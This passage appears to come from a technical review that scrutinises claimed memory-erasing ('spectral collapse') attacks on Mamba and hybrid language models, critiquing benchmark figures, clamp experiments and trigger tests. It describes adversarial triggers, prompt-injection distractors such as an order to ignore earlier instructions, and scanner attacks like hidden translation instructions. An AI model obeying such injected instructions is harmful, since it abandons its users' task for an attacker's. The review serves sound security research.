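The accuracies without an attack are a more serious problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested GPT-Neo-125M, a Transformer almost the same size as Mamba-130M and trained on the same text, the Pile, and it solved 0.75 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.6 per cent, and their own 12-billion-parameter model, further trained on code, solved 28.8 per cent. Bonetto's 48 per cent for Mamba-130M is far above all of these. Even the attacked model's 12 per cent is about the same as the result for GPT-J, which is about 46 times larger.

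Bonetto's model had only general pretraining, so its reported GSM8K score of 61.3 per cent is just as unlikely. When Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), they reached about 55 per cent with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by training it on similar problems and using a second model to choose among its answers. Much smaller models have since done better, but they had specialised training.

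The length of LongBench's documents is another reason to doubt the reported score. Le Mercier and colleagues give a context window of 2,048 tokens for Mamba-2.8B, a larger model in the same family. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mamba Modulation* that Mamba performs significantly worse on texts longer than those seen in training. Mamba-2.8B scored 61.5 per cent on true-or-false questions where the texts were only about 1,800 tokens long. It is hard to believe that a model about a twentieth of its size scored 68.4 per cent on questions about documents several times as long.

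These comparisons do not show what went wrong. The scoring may have been too lenient, the questions may have been simplified, or the numbers may come from another model. An attack cannot remove an ability the model never had, so the losses on these three tasks are weak evidence until someone reproduces the model's scores from before the attack.

### Forcing the radius down

A correlation cannot show that a low radius causes forgetting. Bonetto therefore changed the radius directly while leaving the learned weights and the text alone. Whenever a layer's radius exceeded a chosen target, the experiment rescaled the transition matrix:

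clamped A_t = A_t × (target / radius)

One version clamped all 24 layers and another clamped a single layer. Each condition had 100 prompts.

| Target radius | Accuracy, all layers clamped | Accuracy, one layer clamped |
|---|---|---|
| no clamp | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |

The clamp clearly disrupts the model, but the results do not support a threshold near 0.90, because almost all accuracy is already gone with the clamp at 0.99. Bonetto reports recall above 80 per cent at radii of 0.95 or more when no clamp is applied. Bonetto argues that forcing every layer and token below a limit is different from observing a naturally high radius. That could explain the first column of accuracies but not the second, where only one layer changed.

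It is also unclear what Bonetto measured, because the clamp acts only when the radius is above its target of 0.99, yet the reported averages for ordinary prompts are 0.98 or less. Some tokens may have had higher radii, or the clamp may have used the largest entry in the layer where other experiments used an average over channels. Mamba can easily have entries above 0.99, since its smallest starting step sizes give factors of about 0.999.

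Suppose the layer's radius is 0.999 at every token. The clamp then reduces the retention of every entry in the layer by the same proportion:

| Distance in tokens | Share of normal retention left at 0.99 | At 0.95 | At 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 60% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 40% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A complete loss at every target would therefore make sense for very long prompts, but accuracy on short ones should fall gradually as the target falls. The perfect score without a clamp suggests that the prompts were easier than those in the other recall tests, possibly because the distance was shorter.

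The clamp could also break the model without making it forget. An entry that keeps 0.9999 of its value at each step and receives a constant input of 1 levels off at 10,000. If the clamp lowers the factor to 0.99, the entry levels off at 100. The layer then passes on much smaller numbers than the rest of the network received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

For comparison, in an experiment with a different purpose, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) switched off the recurrent memory of one Mamba-130M layer at a time by keeping its state at zero (*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*). The model had to repeat a six-digit number that appeared at the start of a text. The texts were 600 to 1,000 tokens long, with 1,000 texts at each length. Accuracy dropped notably for only five of the 24 layers (0, 7, 13, 16 and 17). With the memory of layer 0 or layer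 17 switched off, accuracy was zero even at 600 tokens.

In most layers, then, removing the whole memory did less harm than Bonetto's mild clamp did in one layer. The two results are compatible if Bonetto clamped one of the five important layers. Bonetto says the clamp applied to the monitored layer, which was layer 0 for the single-layer detector. But Yamamoto and colleagues caution that the important layers may be essential for processing text in general, not specifically for remembering it over long distances. Harm from a clamp on layer 0 could likewise come from disrupting either function.

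### Ordinary text near the threshold

Bonetto's attack tests and detection tests give different radii for ordinary text. Ordinary prompts in the attack tests average between 0.95 and 0.98, while Wikipedia text in the detection tests averages between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on the model. In the recall experiment, memory became unreliable in that lower range. In another test, a detector set to flag radii below 0.90 flagged 57 per cent of harmless texts, and one set to flag radii below 0.92 flagged all of them.

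Part of the difference may come from how Bonetto summarised the eigenvalues. In a Mamba channel with 16 state entries, the values of A usually start at −1, −2 and so on down to −16. With those values and a step size of 0.02, the largest eigenvalue is 0.98 but the average is 0.85. Averaging over channels, as Yamamoto and colleagues did to get one step size per layer, can change the figure again. Lu and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, assuming a step size of 1, and found values near 1 and near 0 throughout its 48 layers, so an average for a layer describes neither its slow heads nor its fast ones.

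The layer-by-layer results under attack also disagree. In one analysis, layers 0 to 3 stay at about 0.95 and the collapse to below 0.30 occurs mainly in layers 4 to 10. In another, layers 1 to 8 fall to about 0.32 and later layers to about 0.65. Layers 1 to 3 are therefore nearly unaffected in the first analysis but collapsed in the second. The second analysis implies a whole-model average of roughly 0.54, so the headline figure of 0.32 cannot be an average over all layers in that analysis.

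### Larger models and weaker attacks

Bonetto repeated the detection test on three sizes of Mamba, using 250 ordinary texts and 250 attack prompts for each. The attack prompts were shuffled words, not the optimised text of the main experiment.

| Model | Radius, ordinary text | Radius, attack prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.9086 | 0.9090 | +0.0004 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.9205 | 0.9211 | +0.0006 |
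| Mamba-2.8B | 0.8787 | 0.8778 | −0.0009 |

The average radius is slightly higher for the attack prompts in the two smaller models and slightly lower in the largest, Mamba-2.8B. The drop of 0.66 in the main experiment is more than 700 times the largest of these differences. Without a measure of its uncertainty, the decrease of 0.0009 in Mamba-2.8B is too small to support Bonetto's suggestion that larger models might compress hostile text differently.

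These results are consistent with the main experiment, because a weaker attack can have a weaker effect. However, the test across model sizes provides no evidence about spectral collapse in larger models, because no collapse occurred. In another detection test on Mamba-130M, the attacker deliberately kept the radius high, and the attack prompts had an average radius of 0.910, compared with 0.894 for ordinary text.

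Two other experiments used larger models. In the first, Bonetto optimised text on a model with 370 million parameters and gave it to larger ones. Accuracy fell by 38.2 points in Mamba-1.4B and 28.7 points in Mamba-2.8B. Bonetto compares these losses with the 52.5-point loss in the main experiment and concludes that attacks weaken with scale, but the 52.5-point loss was in Mamba-130M, not the model used to create the text. The second experiment, a search on Mamba-1.4B, lowered the mean radius by up to 0.557. Neither experiment reports both accuracy and the radius, so neither shows the two falling together in a larger model.

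### The missing control

If the attack works through the recurrent state, the same text should do much less harm to a Transformer. To check whether the effect was specific to recurrent models, Bonetto tested GPT-2, a small Transformer, using internal measurements in place of the spectral radius. These measurements separated attack prompts from harmless ones perfectly, but so did a simple comparison of the prompts' wording. Bonetto therefore calls the result inconclusive.

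The failed control also makes the Mamba results harder to interpret. If the attack prompts can be identified by their wording alone, they differ from ordinary text in many ways besides their effect on the spectral radius. Such unusual text may cause a model to make errors whether or not it erases the model's memory.

Le Mercier and colleagues have better evidence on this point. Five of their seven hand-written triggers significantly reduced Mamba-2.8B's accuracy, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. These losses are smaller than Bonetto's, but the model's accuracy was only 11.5 points above guessing to begin with. SmolLM3-3B, a Transformer of similar size, had a skill score of 1.000 without a trigger and never fell below 0.983 with one. The two models are not fully matched, because SmolLM3 had been trained to follow instructions and Mamba had not. Pythia is a closer match in size and training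 data, but it scored so low without a trigger that its score could not fall much further. The study did not measure the spectral radius, so its results support a weakness in Mamba but do not show that spectral collapse causes it.

Bonetto argues that monitoring the radius will catch every effective attack. This assumes that such an attack must push the radius below a critical value for at least one token, which Bonetto acknowledges has empirical support but no proof. The clamp cannot prove it, because it shows at most that lowering the radius is enough to cause failure, not that every failure requires a lower radius.

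The shuffled prompts could test the assumption, but Bonetto does not report how they affected accuracy. If they impaired recall while the average radius barely changed, they would be possible counterexamples, although averaging could mask a brief drop at one token. If they did not impair recall, they were not effective attacks on memory.

### Experiments that would repair the evidence

The most useful experiment would keep the facts, the question and the distance between them fixed, and change only the text in between. Comparing equal lengths of ordinary text, random tokens and attack text would show how much of the loss is specific to the attack. Recording the step sizes in every channel would show how much is retained from the facts to the question, so there would be no need to choose between an average and a maximum. The experiment should also run the same prompts on a Transformer that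 performs equally well without an attack.

The clamp needs a control with a target of 1, where the code runs but should change nothing. Any loss of accuracy in that control would reveal a fault in the experiment. Restoring the layer's output to its normal size would separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of unusually small numbers. Testing targets between 0.99 and 1 would show whether accuracy falls gradually.

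The clamp could also test a prediction of the theory. A layer whose slowest entry has a decay factor of 0.99 retains about as much after 100 tokens as one with a factor of 0.999 retains after 1,000. If loss of retention causes the errors, the two settings should do similar damage at those distances when the slow entries hold the answer. If accuracy depends on the target but not the distance, the clamp is probably disrupting something other than memory.

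## Does it happen in the hybrid models that people deploy?

Most experiments so far used small models without attention layers, whereas large language models with recurrent layers usually combine them with attention. Le Mercier and colleagues ran their memory test on two deployed hybrids, and hand-written triggers caused little or no loss. The one apparent collapse may be a scoring error. However, none of these tests used a trigger optimised against the hybrid itself.

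### Which models contain recurrent layers

Several large families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now hybrids:

| Model | Type of recurrent layer | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 hybrids (IBM) | Mamba-2 | 9 |
| Jamba (AI21 Labs) | Mamba | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | Mamba-2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5-4B (Alibaba) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
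| Kimi Linear (Moonshot) | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 |
| Falcon-H1 (Technology Innovation Institute) | Mamba-2 | both in every layer |

Kimi-K3 also has recurrent layers, whose decay Yu and colleagues estimated. The table leaves out closed models, because outsiders cannot inspect their layers.

The ratios exclude layers that do not pass information between tokens. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) counts 52 layers in Nemotron 3 Nano: 23 Mamba-2 layers, 6 attention layers and 23 mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many small networks. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the model has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion of them for each token. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a version with 120 billion parameters and 88 layers, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters.

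*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives speed as the reason for using so few attention layers, whose stores of keys and values grow with each token. In the published dimensions of Nemotron 3 Super, one Mamba-2 layer has 128 heads with 64 × 128 state entries each, or about 1.05 million numbers in total. One attention layer stores 512 numbers per token, so it reaches that size after 2,048 tokens and holds 51 million numbers after 100,000.

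### How attention can recover what recurrent layers lose

An attention layer stores a passage's keys and values as it processes the passage, and a later trigger cannot change them. The layer can therefore still retrieve the content when the question arrives, even if every recurrent layer has lost it. In principle, a single attention layer can be enough to find a fact.

A trigger can still make attention retrieve mostly the wrong tokens, even though the answer is still stored in the model. Suppose that a query scores 10 for the token that holds the answer and 0 for each of 1,000 other tokens. Attention exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so the answer gets 96 per cent of the weight. The query depends on the recurrent layers below, and the trigger can alter their output. If this lowers the answer's score to 5, its weight falls to 13 per cent. If the query stays the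 same but six trigger tokens also score 10, the answer's weight falls to 14 per cent.

Attention helps less when no single token holds the answer. For example, a recurrent layer might keep a running count of the items in a list. If a trigger erased the count, the attention layers would have to find and recount all the items.

The attention layers may also rely on the recurrent layers to track token order. Nemotron 3 Nano has no positional embeddings, which give many attention layers the position of each token, so its attention layers must infer order in other ways, possibly from the recurrent layers' output. Damage to the recurrent layers could therefore make the model worse at identifying which of two conflicting statements came later.

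The trigger's position also matters, because a trigger before the passage can alter the recurrent outputs from which the attention layers compute the passage's keys and values. In the memory tests on hybrids, the trigger came after the passage, where attention is most likely to recover the content.

### Jamba and the hand-written triggers

Le Mercier and colleagues tested Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, on their memory test, RoBench-25. In this test, the model reads a scientific abstract, followed by the trigger and several unrelated abstracts, and then answers true-or-false questions about the first abstract.

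Jamba's skill score was between 0.992 and 1.000 in all four versions of the prompt, both without a trigger and with each of the seven hand-written triggers. With 240 answers per condition, a score of 0.992 means one wrong answer. Five of the same triggers significantly reduced the accuracy of Mamba-2.8B.

This is good evidence that Jamba can still answer simple questions after such a trigger, but it does not show that the recurrent layers retained the passage. They may have lost it while the attention layers supplied the answer. The test was also so easy for Jamba that moderate damage might not have lowered the score.

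Le Mercier and colleagues kept their prompts short enough to fit the 2,048-token windows of the smaller models, although the Jamba family can handle 256,000 tokens. Using their full set of abstracts would make prompts about 32,000 tokens long, giving attention many more tokens to search. This harder test could show whether the hybrid's protection weakens at that length.

### The end-of-text trigger

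The 12-token trigger with the end-of-document marker, which Le Mercier and colleagues found by searching on Mamba-2.8B, appeared to have a far greater effect. It reduced Jamba's skill score to 0, as it had for Mamba and the Transformer Pythia. Three instruction-tuned Transformers (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B) resisted it.

Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the trigger probably exploits more than recurrence, because special tokens can also disrupt attention. This is plausible because developers often use such tokens to separate unrelated documents in training data, so a recurrent or attention-based model could learn to disregard whatever comes before them. But Pythia's result adds little support, because its score was at most 0.058 even without a trigger.

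The zeros may also come from the decoding fault that cut letters off some models' answers. The program left special tokens out of the decoded text, then removed as many characters from the start as the original prompt contained, to leave only the answer. If a model's vocabulary treats the end-of-text marker as a special token, the decoded prompt is 13 characters shorter than the original, so the program also removes the first 13 characters of the answer. This would delete "True" or "False" completely, and the clipped score would be 0 even if every answer was right.

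Some direct evidence supports this explanation. One of the triggers tested on Mamba was the end-of-text marker on its own, which gave an accuracy below 5 per cent. Le Mercier and colleagues attribute this result to the decoding fault and warn against reading it as a successful attack. But they still say that the marker collapsed Mamba, Pythia and Jamba.

The fault could also explain why the Llama models seemed immune. Their end-of-text marker is spelled differently, so they would process the marker in the trigger as ordinary text, which the decoder would keep. Mamba-2's result does not fit this explanation. It scored 0.150 with the marker and 0.117 without a trigger, so the fault cannot have deleted its answers, though a different program may have scored that test. Until someone checks the stored answers, Jamba's score of 0 is not reliable evidence that it lost any information.

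### Nemotron 3 Nano

Le Mercier and colleagues also tested Nemotron 3 Nano and allowed it to answer only "True" or "False" so that it could not reason in writing first. Its skill score was 0.892 without a trigger and between 0.900 and 1.000 with six of the seven hand-written triggers. With the end-of-text marker, the score was 0.958.

The seventh trigger lowered the score to 0.683. It is written like a system message, with an instruction to ignore the earlier text as spam. It also contains the kind of punctuation that caused the decoding fault in Mamba and several Transformers, so the score needs checking.

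The known form of the fault cannot explain the result, because it would have reduced accuracy to 0, as it did in Mamba. Nemotron's score of 0.683 corresponds to 202 correct answers out of 240, compared with 227 without a trigger. A fault that affected only some prompts could still have contributed, and counting the invalid answers would reveal it.

Nemotron's loss of 25 answers is unlikely to be chance, but it could have a cause other than forgetting. Its errors fell from 13 without a trigger to none with the trigger that gave the highest score, so the wording of the prompt can change its answers without erasing its memory. The trigger that harmed Nemotron did little harm to the purely recurrent models. After correction for the fault, it lowered Mamba's accuracy by less than two percentage points and raised Mamba-2's skill score from 0.117 to 0.267. Nemotron may have followed the trigger's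 instruction to ignore the text. Testing a trigger of the same form with an instruction to remember the text would help distinguish this from forgetting.

Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that Nemotron has a stronger defence than Jamba because it has almost twice as many attention layers for each recurrent layer. But the models also differ in size, training and type of recurrent layer, so comparing them does not test this explanation, and Jamba actually scored higher.

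Resistance to a fixed set of phrases is also weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who searches for more harmful ones. Le Mercier and colleagues ran such a search on Mamba-2 but left one on Nemotron to future work.

### Do triggers make prompt injection easier?

If a trigger made a hybrid forget its original instruction, the model might follow an attacker's injected instruction instead.

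Le Mercier and colleagues tested this with three tasks: sentiment analysis, spam detection and removing duplicate sentences. They placed different distractors before the injected instruction and measured the attack success value, the model's average score on the attacker's task:

| Distractor | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| escape characters, such as line breaks | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
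| order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| fake answer to the original task | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| all three combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The combined distractor raised the value by 0.253 in Jamba and 0.107 in the smaller Llama, and lowered it by 0.107 in the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues interpret the large increase in Jamba as clean evidence of a weakness specific to recurrent layers.

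The results for the separate distractors make that interpretation doubtful. A fake answer multiplied the value by 1.455 in Jamba and by 1.463 in the larger Llama, which has no recurrent layers. The absolute increase was larger in Jamba (0.223 compared with 0.126). Escape characters raised the value more in the larger Llama than in Jamba. The combined distractor failed on that Llama, probably because it includes the order to ignore earlier instructions, which lowered the value when used alone.

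Three models are too few to separate the effect of recurrence from the effects of size and training. The two Llama models have the same basic architecture, yet their responses to the combined distractor differ by 0.214, which is more than the 0.146 difference between Jamba and the smaller Llama.

The memory test gives another reason to doubt that forgetting explains the result, because its hand-written triggers use the same three strategies and left Jamba's recall almost perfect. Jamba may instead have treated the distractors as the end of the original task and the start of a new one. One could test this by asking the model to repeat its original instruction after the injection. If it could do so and still followed the attacker's instruction, it would not have forgotten the original.

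### Comparisons with similar training

In *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025) grouped nine models by training data to reduce the effect of training differences on their comparisons. The first group contained five models with 2.7 to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile: Mamba, Mamba-2, two Transformers and a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention. The second paired the purely recurrent Falcon-Mamba-7B with the Transformer Falcon-7B. The third paired Llama-3.2-3B with Llamba-3B, a Mamba-2 model made by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another.

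They used four attacks from a public security scanner and gave each prompt to each model 25 times. The attacks tried to make the models

- produce control codes that can disrupt a computer terminal;
- repeat a word indefinitely until they output other text, possibly from their training data;
- follow an instruction hidden in a text for translation from English to French; and
- write code that relies on software packages that do not exist.

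Many of the prompts were near-copies. To avoid counting these as independent evidence, Llewellyn and colleagues grouped prompts with similar meanings and estimated a success rate, with its uncertainty, for each group.

Neither architecture was more resistant overall. The distilled Llamba resisted the repetition attack better than Llama-3.2-3B, and most of the other Transformers also seemed relatively vulnerable to it. Falcon-Mamba was more vulnerable than Falcon-7B to requests for control codes. Transformers generally resisted the translation and package attacks better, except for one of the two trained on the Pile.

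Llewellyn and colleagues also compared models with similar mathematical ability. In the middle of the range, models with Mamba-2 layers were the most vulnerable to the hidden translation instruction. Of the four attacks, this is the most similar to the injections tested on Jamba, and the result is consistent with the Jamba findings. However, Llamba was substantially more robust than the others to control codes and repetition, so Mamba-2 layers do not make a model weaker against every attack.

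None of the four attacks measures memory. The example prompts are a sentence or two long, so a model has little time to forget its instructions. A more direct test of spectral collapse would use the matched models from the first group and increase the distance between the original instruction and the injected one. If forgetting makes the models vulnerable, the recurrent models should become easier to attack as the distance grows, and the hybrid should be affected less.

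### The spectral radius in Zamba2

Zamba2-2.7B is the only hybrid in which Bonetto measured the spectral radius. It combines Mamba-2 layers with attention layers that share their weights. Bonetto optimised attack text on Mamba-130M, then tested it unchanged on Zamba2, using 125 attack prompts and 125 ordinary prompts for comparison. The average radius was 0.294 on the ordinary prompts and 0.256 on the attack prompts.

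Zamba2's radius on ordinary text is lower than the 0.32 that Bonetto reported for Mamba-130M under attack. A radius that indicates collapse in one model can be normal in another, so each architecture needs its own baseline.

If every head had these average decay factors, the attack would make almost no practical difference, because old content would fall to a thousandth of its size after 5.6 tokens of ordinary text and 5.1 tokens of attack text. But the averages could also come from a mixture of fast and slow heads, like the one Lu and colleagues found in a Mamba-2 model, with the slow heads holding most of the useful memory. To tell whether the attack harmed Zamba2's memory, we would need to know how its slowest heads changed.

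Bonetto attributes the low radius to the attention layers, which could handle long-range memory while the recurrent layers handle nearby text. This may be true of Zamba2, but it is not a general rule for hybrids, since Yu and colleagues estimated a median decay factor of 0.969 for Qwen3-Next, which also has attention layers.

The Zamba2 experiment reports no task accuracy, so it cannot show that the model lost any information. It also compares ordinary prompts with text generated by an optimiser, without random or shuffled text as a control, so the small fall in the spectral radius could be a response to unfamiliar wording in general.

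### Public incidents

None of the studies discussed here documents an attack on a deployed model's recurrent memory outside a laboratory. The closest real cases are prompt injections. Le Mercier and colleagues cite reports of people hiding instructions to language models in scientific papers, where an automated reviewer or literature tool might read them. Such instructions can also work on Transformers, so these cases are not evidence of spectral collapse.

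The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. A model that has lost part of a document may give a wrong answer, and its users would have little reason to suspect the recurrent layers. To identify the cause, an operator would need the full prompt and a way to rerun it without the suspicious text, preferably while recording the step sizes.

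## Does the same failure occur without an attacker?

Recurrent models also lose information when they read ordinary text, so an attack shows a separate weakness only if it causes more loss than ordinary text of the same length. Suppose a model's recall falls from 90 to 60 per cent when 1,000 ordinary tokens separate a fact from the question, and from 90 to 50 per cent when 1,000 attack tokens do. The attack then accounts for only 10 of the 40 points lost, because ordinary text would have caused the other 30.

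Recurrent models can perform very poorly even without an attacker. Lu and colleagues measured an average score of 8.75 out of 100 for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters on seven LongBench tasks, far below the 68.4 per cent that Bonetto reported for a much smaller model before any attack.

### Too little forgetting on long text

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked Mamba-2 models to recall a five-digit pass key from a long text. The models with 370 and 780 million parameters recalled it almost perfectly within 8,000 tokens, but poorly or not at all beyond 16,000. They failed even when the key was near the end of the text. A model that only forgot old content would still recall recent content, so Chen and colleagues concluded that these models forget too little and old content interferes with new.

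An earlier title of the paper called this failure "state collapse", but it is almost the opposite of spectral collapse. In one layer, three of the eight heads that Chen and colleagues plotted still held more than 99.7 per cent of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens, a decay factor of about 0.9999996 per token.

Keeping everything can be harmful because stored values interfere with each other. In Mamba-2, the input weight B_t acts as a key with 128 dimensions, and two random keys of length one typically overlap by about 0.09. If a head stored 8,192 equally large values under random keys without forgetting any, the overlaps would add up to an error about eight times as large as the value being retrieved. With a decay factor of 0.99, only about the last 50 tokens would matter, and the error would be about 0.6 times the value. Trained models store information selectively, so their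 errors should be smaller, but the same interference can build up.

As a test, Chen and colleagues made the models forget more without retraining them. One method multiplied every input weight by 0.75 and every decay factor by 0.9999, which leaves about 4 per cent of the old content after 32,000 tokens. Another subtracted everything older than a fixed number of tokens. Both improved predictions on long texts.

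A third method, shrinking the step sizes, also helped, even though it makes the model forget less. Smaller steps also make the model write less into the state. All three methods limit how much accumulates in the state, so the results are better evidence that an overfull state is harmful than that slow forgetting alone is the cause.

### How much text fills the state?

Chen and colleagues argue that the models never learned to forget because their training texts were too short to fill the state. They trained a 370-million-parameter model from scratch on texts of 512 tokens. Early in training, it could recall a pass key from longer texts. As training continued, recall improved on texts of up to 512 tokens and declined on longer ones.

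They then looked for the shortest training length at which a model learns to forget. A model passed if, on texts of a million tokens, its loss never exceeded twice the highest loss within the training length. The results fitted a straight line:

T = 5.172 N − 4.469

Here N is the size of the state in millions of numbers and T is the training length in thousands of tokens. The fit is almost perfect (R² above 0.999), but it uses at most five model sizes. For the 780-million-parameter model, whose state has 19.3 million numbers, the formula gives a training length of about 95,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues found that this model still failed when trained on texts shorter than 128,000 tokens. They lacked the resources to train on longer ones, so they did not confirm the prediction.

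A full state can still hold a distinctive fact. After further training on longer texts, the 370-million-parameter model recalled pass keys almost perfectly from inputs of 256,000 tokens. The filler in this test is repetitive, so a longer input adds hardly any information to store.

### States the model has never seen

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) offer a broader explanation in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. They argue that long texts produce states that never occurred in training, which the model has not learned to use. They give 2,048 tokens as the training length of the official Mamba and Mamba-2 models, while Chen and colleagues give 8,000 for Mamba-2. The shorter figure is more credible, since Gu co-developed both models. It would mean the pass-key test failed at roughly four to eight times the training length, rather than just beyond it.

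Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured how strongly early tokens affect a late prediction. Their measure, Effective Remembrance, compares the model's next-token probabilities given the full text with those given only its recent part:

EffRem_T(t) = ½ Σ |q(x | all tokens up to T) − q(x | tokens t to T)|

The sum runs over the vocabulary. A value of 0 means removing the first t tokens does not change the prediction, and 1 means the predictions with and without them do not overlap. At four times the training length, the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model had high values even when only the earliest tokens were removed.

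The value can be high even if the model recalls nothing from the beginning of the text. If a long text pushes the state into an unfamiliar range, the prediction from the full text may be nonsense while the prediction from the recent part is sensible. The two then differ greatly, which looks like excessive memory.

The better evidence that unfamiliar states cause the failure comes from training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training Mamba-2 for 100 steps, usually starting each text from the final state of another text. The models then handled texts of 32,000 tokens, although their states were larger than before this training at almost every position. A large state is therefore not harmful if the model has learned to use it.

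Lu and colleagues measured how far the state moves outside its usual range, using a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on books. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Text length in tokens | Largest state norm | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 161 | 9.5 |
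| 4,000 | 166 | 10.5 |
| 8,000 | 876 | 25.5 |
| 16,000 | 1,241 | 116 |
| 32,000 | 1,202 | 634 |
| 64,000 | 1,243 | 1,479 |

The state stops growing at about 16,000 tokens, while perplexity keeps rising. But if each perplexity is an average over the whole text, perplexity would be about 3,500 both for tokens 16,000 to 32,000 and for tokens 32,000 to 64,000, so the damage would level off too.

State entries that decay slowly can explain this pattern. An entry that keeps 0.9999 of its value at each token and receives a constant input reaches only 19 per cent of its final size after 2,048 tokens, the training length, but more than 99 per cent after 64,000. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* proves that the state stays bounded, but the entry still grows to more than five times its size at the training length.

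The growth in the table comes from too little forgetting, which happens when eigenvalues are near 1. Lu and colleagues argue that the state explodes in this case and vanishes when eigenvalues are near 0. The second claim is wrong, because an eigenvalue of 0 reduces the state update to h_t = B_t x_t, so the state loses its old content but still holds the current token's. Their formula for the state's expected size incorrectly tends to zero here.

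### Recency bias and over-smoothing

Other recurrent models do forget too much. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that a token's influence on later outputs of the same layer falls at least exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the largest decay factor. They call this recency bias because recent tokens dominate.

The theorem is compatible with the findings of Chen and colleagues, because exponential decay can be very slow. If a token's influence is multiplied by 0.9999996 at each later token, it takes about 1.7 million tokens to fall by half.

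In a test on long documents, the Mamba-2 model Mamba-Codestral-7B was worse at finding a statement near the beginning than near the end, while position made little difference to the Transformer Mistral-7B. One would expect this pattern if Mamba-Codestral forgets too much.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of random noise in part of the input. They trained small models to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, each processed as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, and added noise to the first or last 32 pixels.

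| Model | Accuracy without noise | Noise on last 32 pixels | Noise on first 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 12.6% | 65.8% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 56.9% | 65.4% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Guessing gives 10 per cent, so noise on the last 32 pixels left Mamba with almost no ability to classify the images. Those pixels are only the bottom row, which rarely shows what the object is. The noise must have disrupted what the model had stored from the other 992 pixels, or how it used that information. Overwriting the state would explain the result, but Wang and colleagues did not report the step sizes during the test. Recency bias alone does not explain it, because H3 has the same bias and lost only 8.5 points.

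Nobody optimised the noise, so it is closer to an ordinary fault, such as a damaged sensor, than to the adversarial attack the paper calls it. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models may likewise neglect instructions at the start of a prompt when hostile text comes at the end. They did not test this, and the image results do not establish it.

Their second theorem concerns over-smoothing, in which the states at different tokens become more alike. It is closely related to the rank collapse described earlier. Under certain conditions, the largest difference between two states in a layer is at most

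1 − a^(T−1)

times the largest difference between the inputs written to them, where a is the layer's smallest decay factor and T is the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens, this is 0.63 if a is 0.999, but 0.99996 if a is 0.99. The theorem therefore guarantees noticeable smoothing on long texts only if every entry decays very slowly.

In experiments, token vectors became similar faster with depth in a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model than in a Transformer of the same size. Among models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, those with more than 48 layers made worse predictions than those with 16. Over-smoothing may explain this, although very deep networks can be hard to train for other reasons.

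### Facts that never enter the state

A model can also fail a memory test because it never stored the fact. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models (7 to 8 billion parameters) a name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Since the name came first, the models only had to store one number, but their accuracy still fell as the phone book grew.

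Putting a marker word before the correct entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. Yarden and colleagues then removed the marker but copied in the step sizes the model had used for the ten digits when the marker was present. This restored almost all the improvement. Multiplying the step sizes for those digits by a large factor made recall nearly perfect, and shrinking them brought it close to zero.

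The model apparently identifies the relevant entry too late. When the marker was absent, Yarden and colleagues could reliably detect an entry's relevance in its token vectors only after nearly ten layers. The step sizes didn't reflect that relevance until several layers later, after many of the layers that should have stored the number had processed it.

The experiment also reverses the usual link between the spectral radius and memory. Recall improved with larger step sizes, which lower the radius at the ten digits, and almost disappeared with smaller ones, which raise it. Whether a large step size helps therefore depends on whether the question is about content from earlier tokens or from the current one.

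### Low-precision arithmetic

In tests by Halloran and colleagues, rounding to 16 bits changed Mamba's average exam accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Quantisation saves memory by storing numbers in only 8 or 4 bits. In *COBRA*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) measured several quantised models before attacking them. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a short passage, which usually requires information from earlier sentences. In PIQA, it chooses the better of two solutions to an everyday problem.

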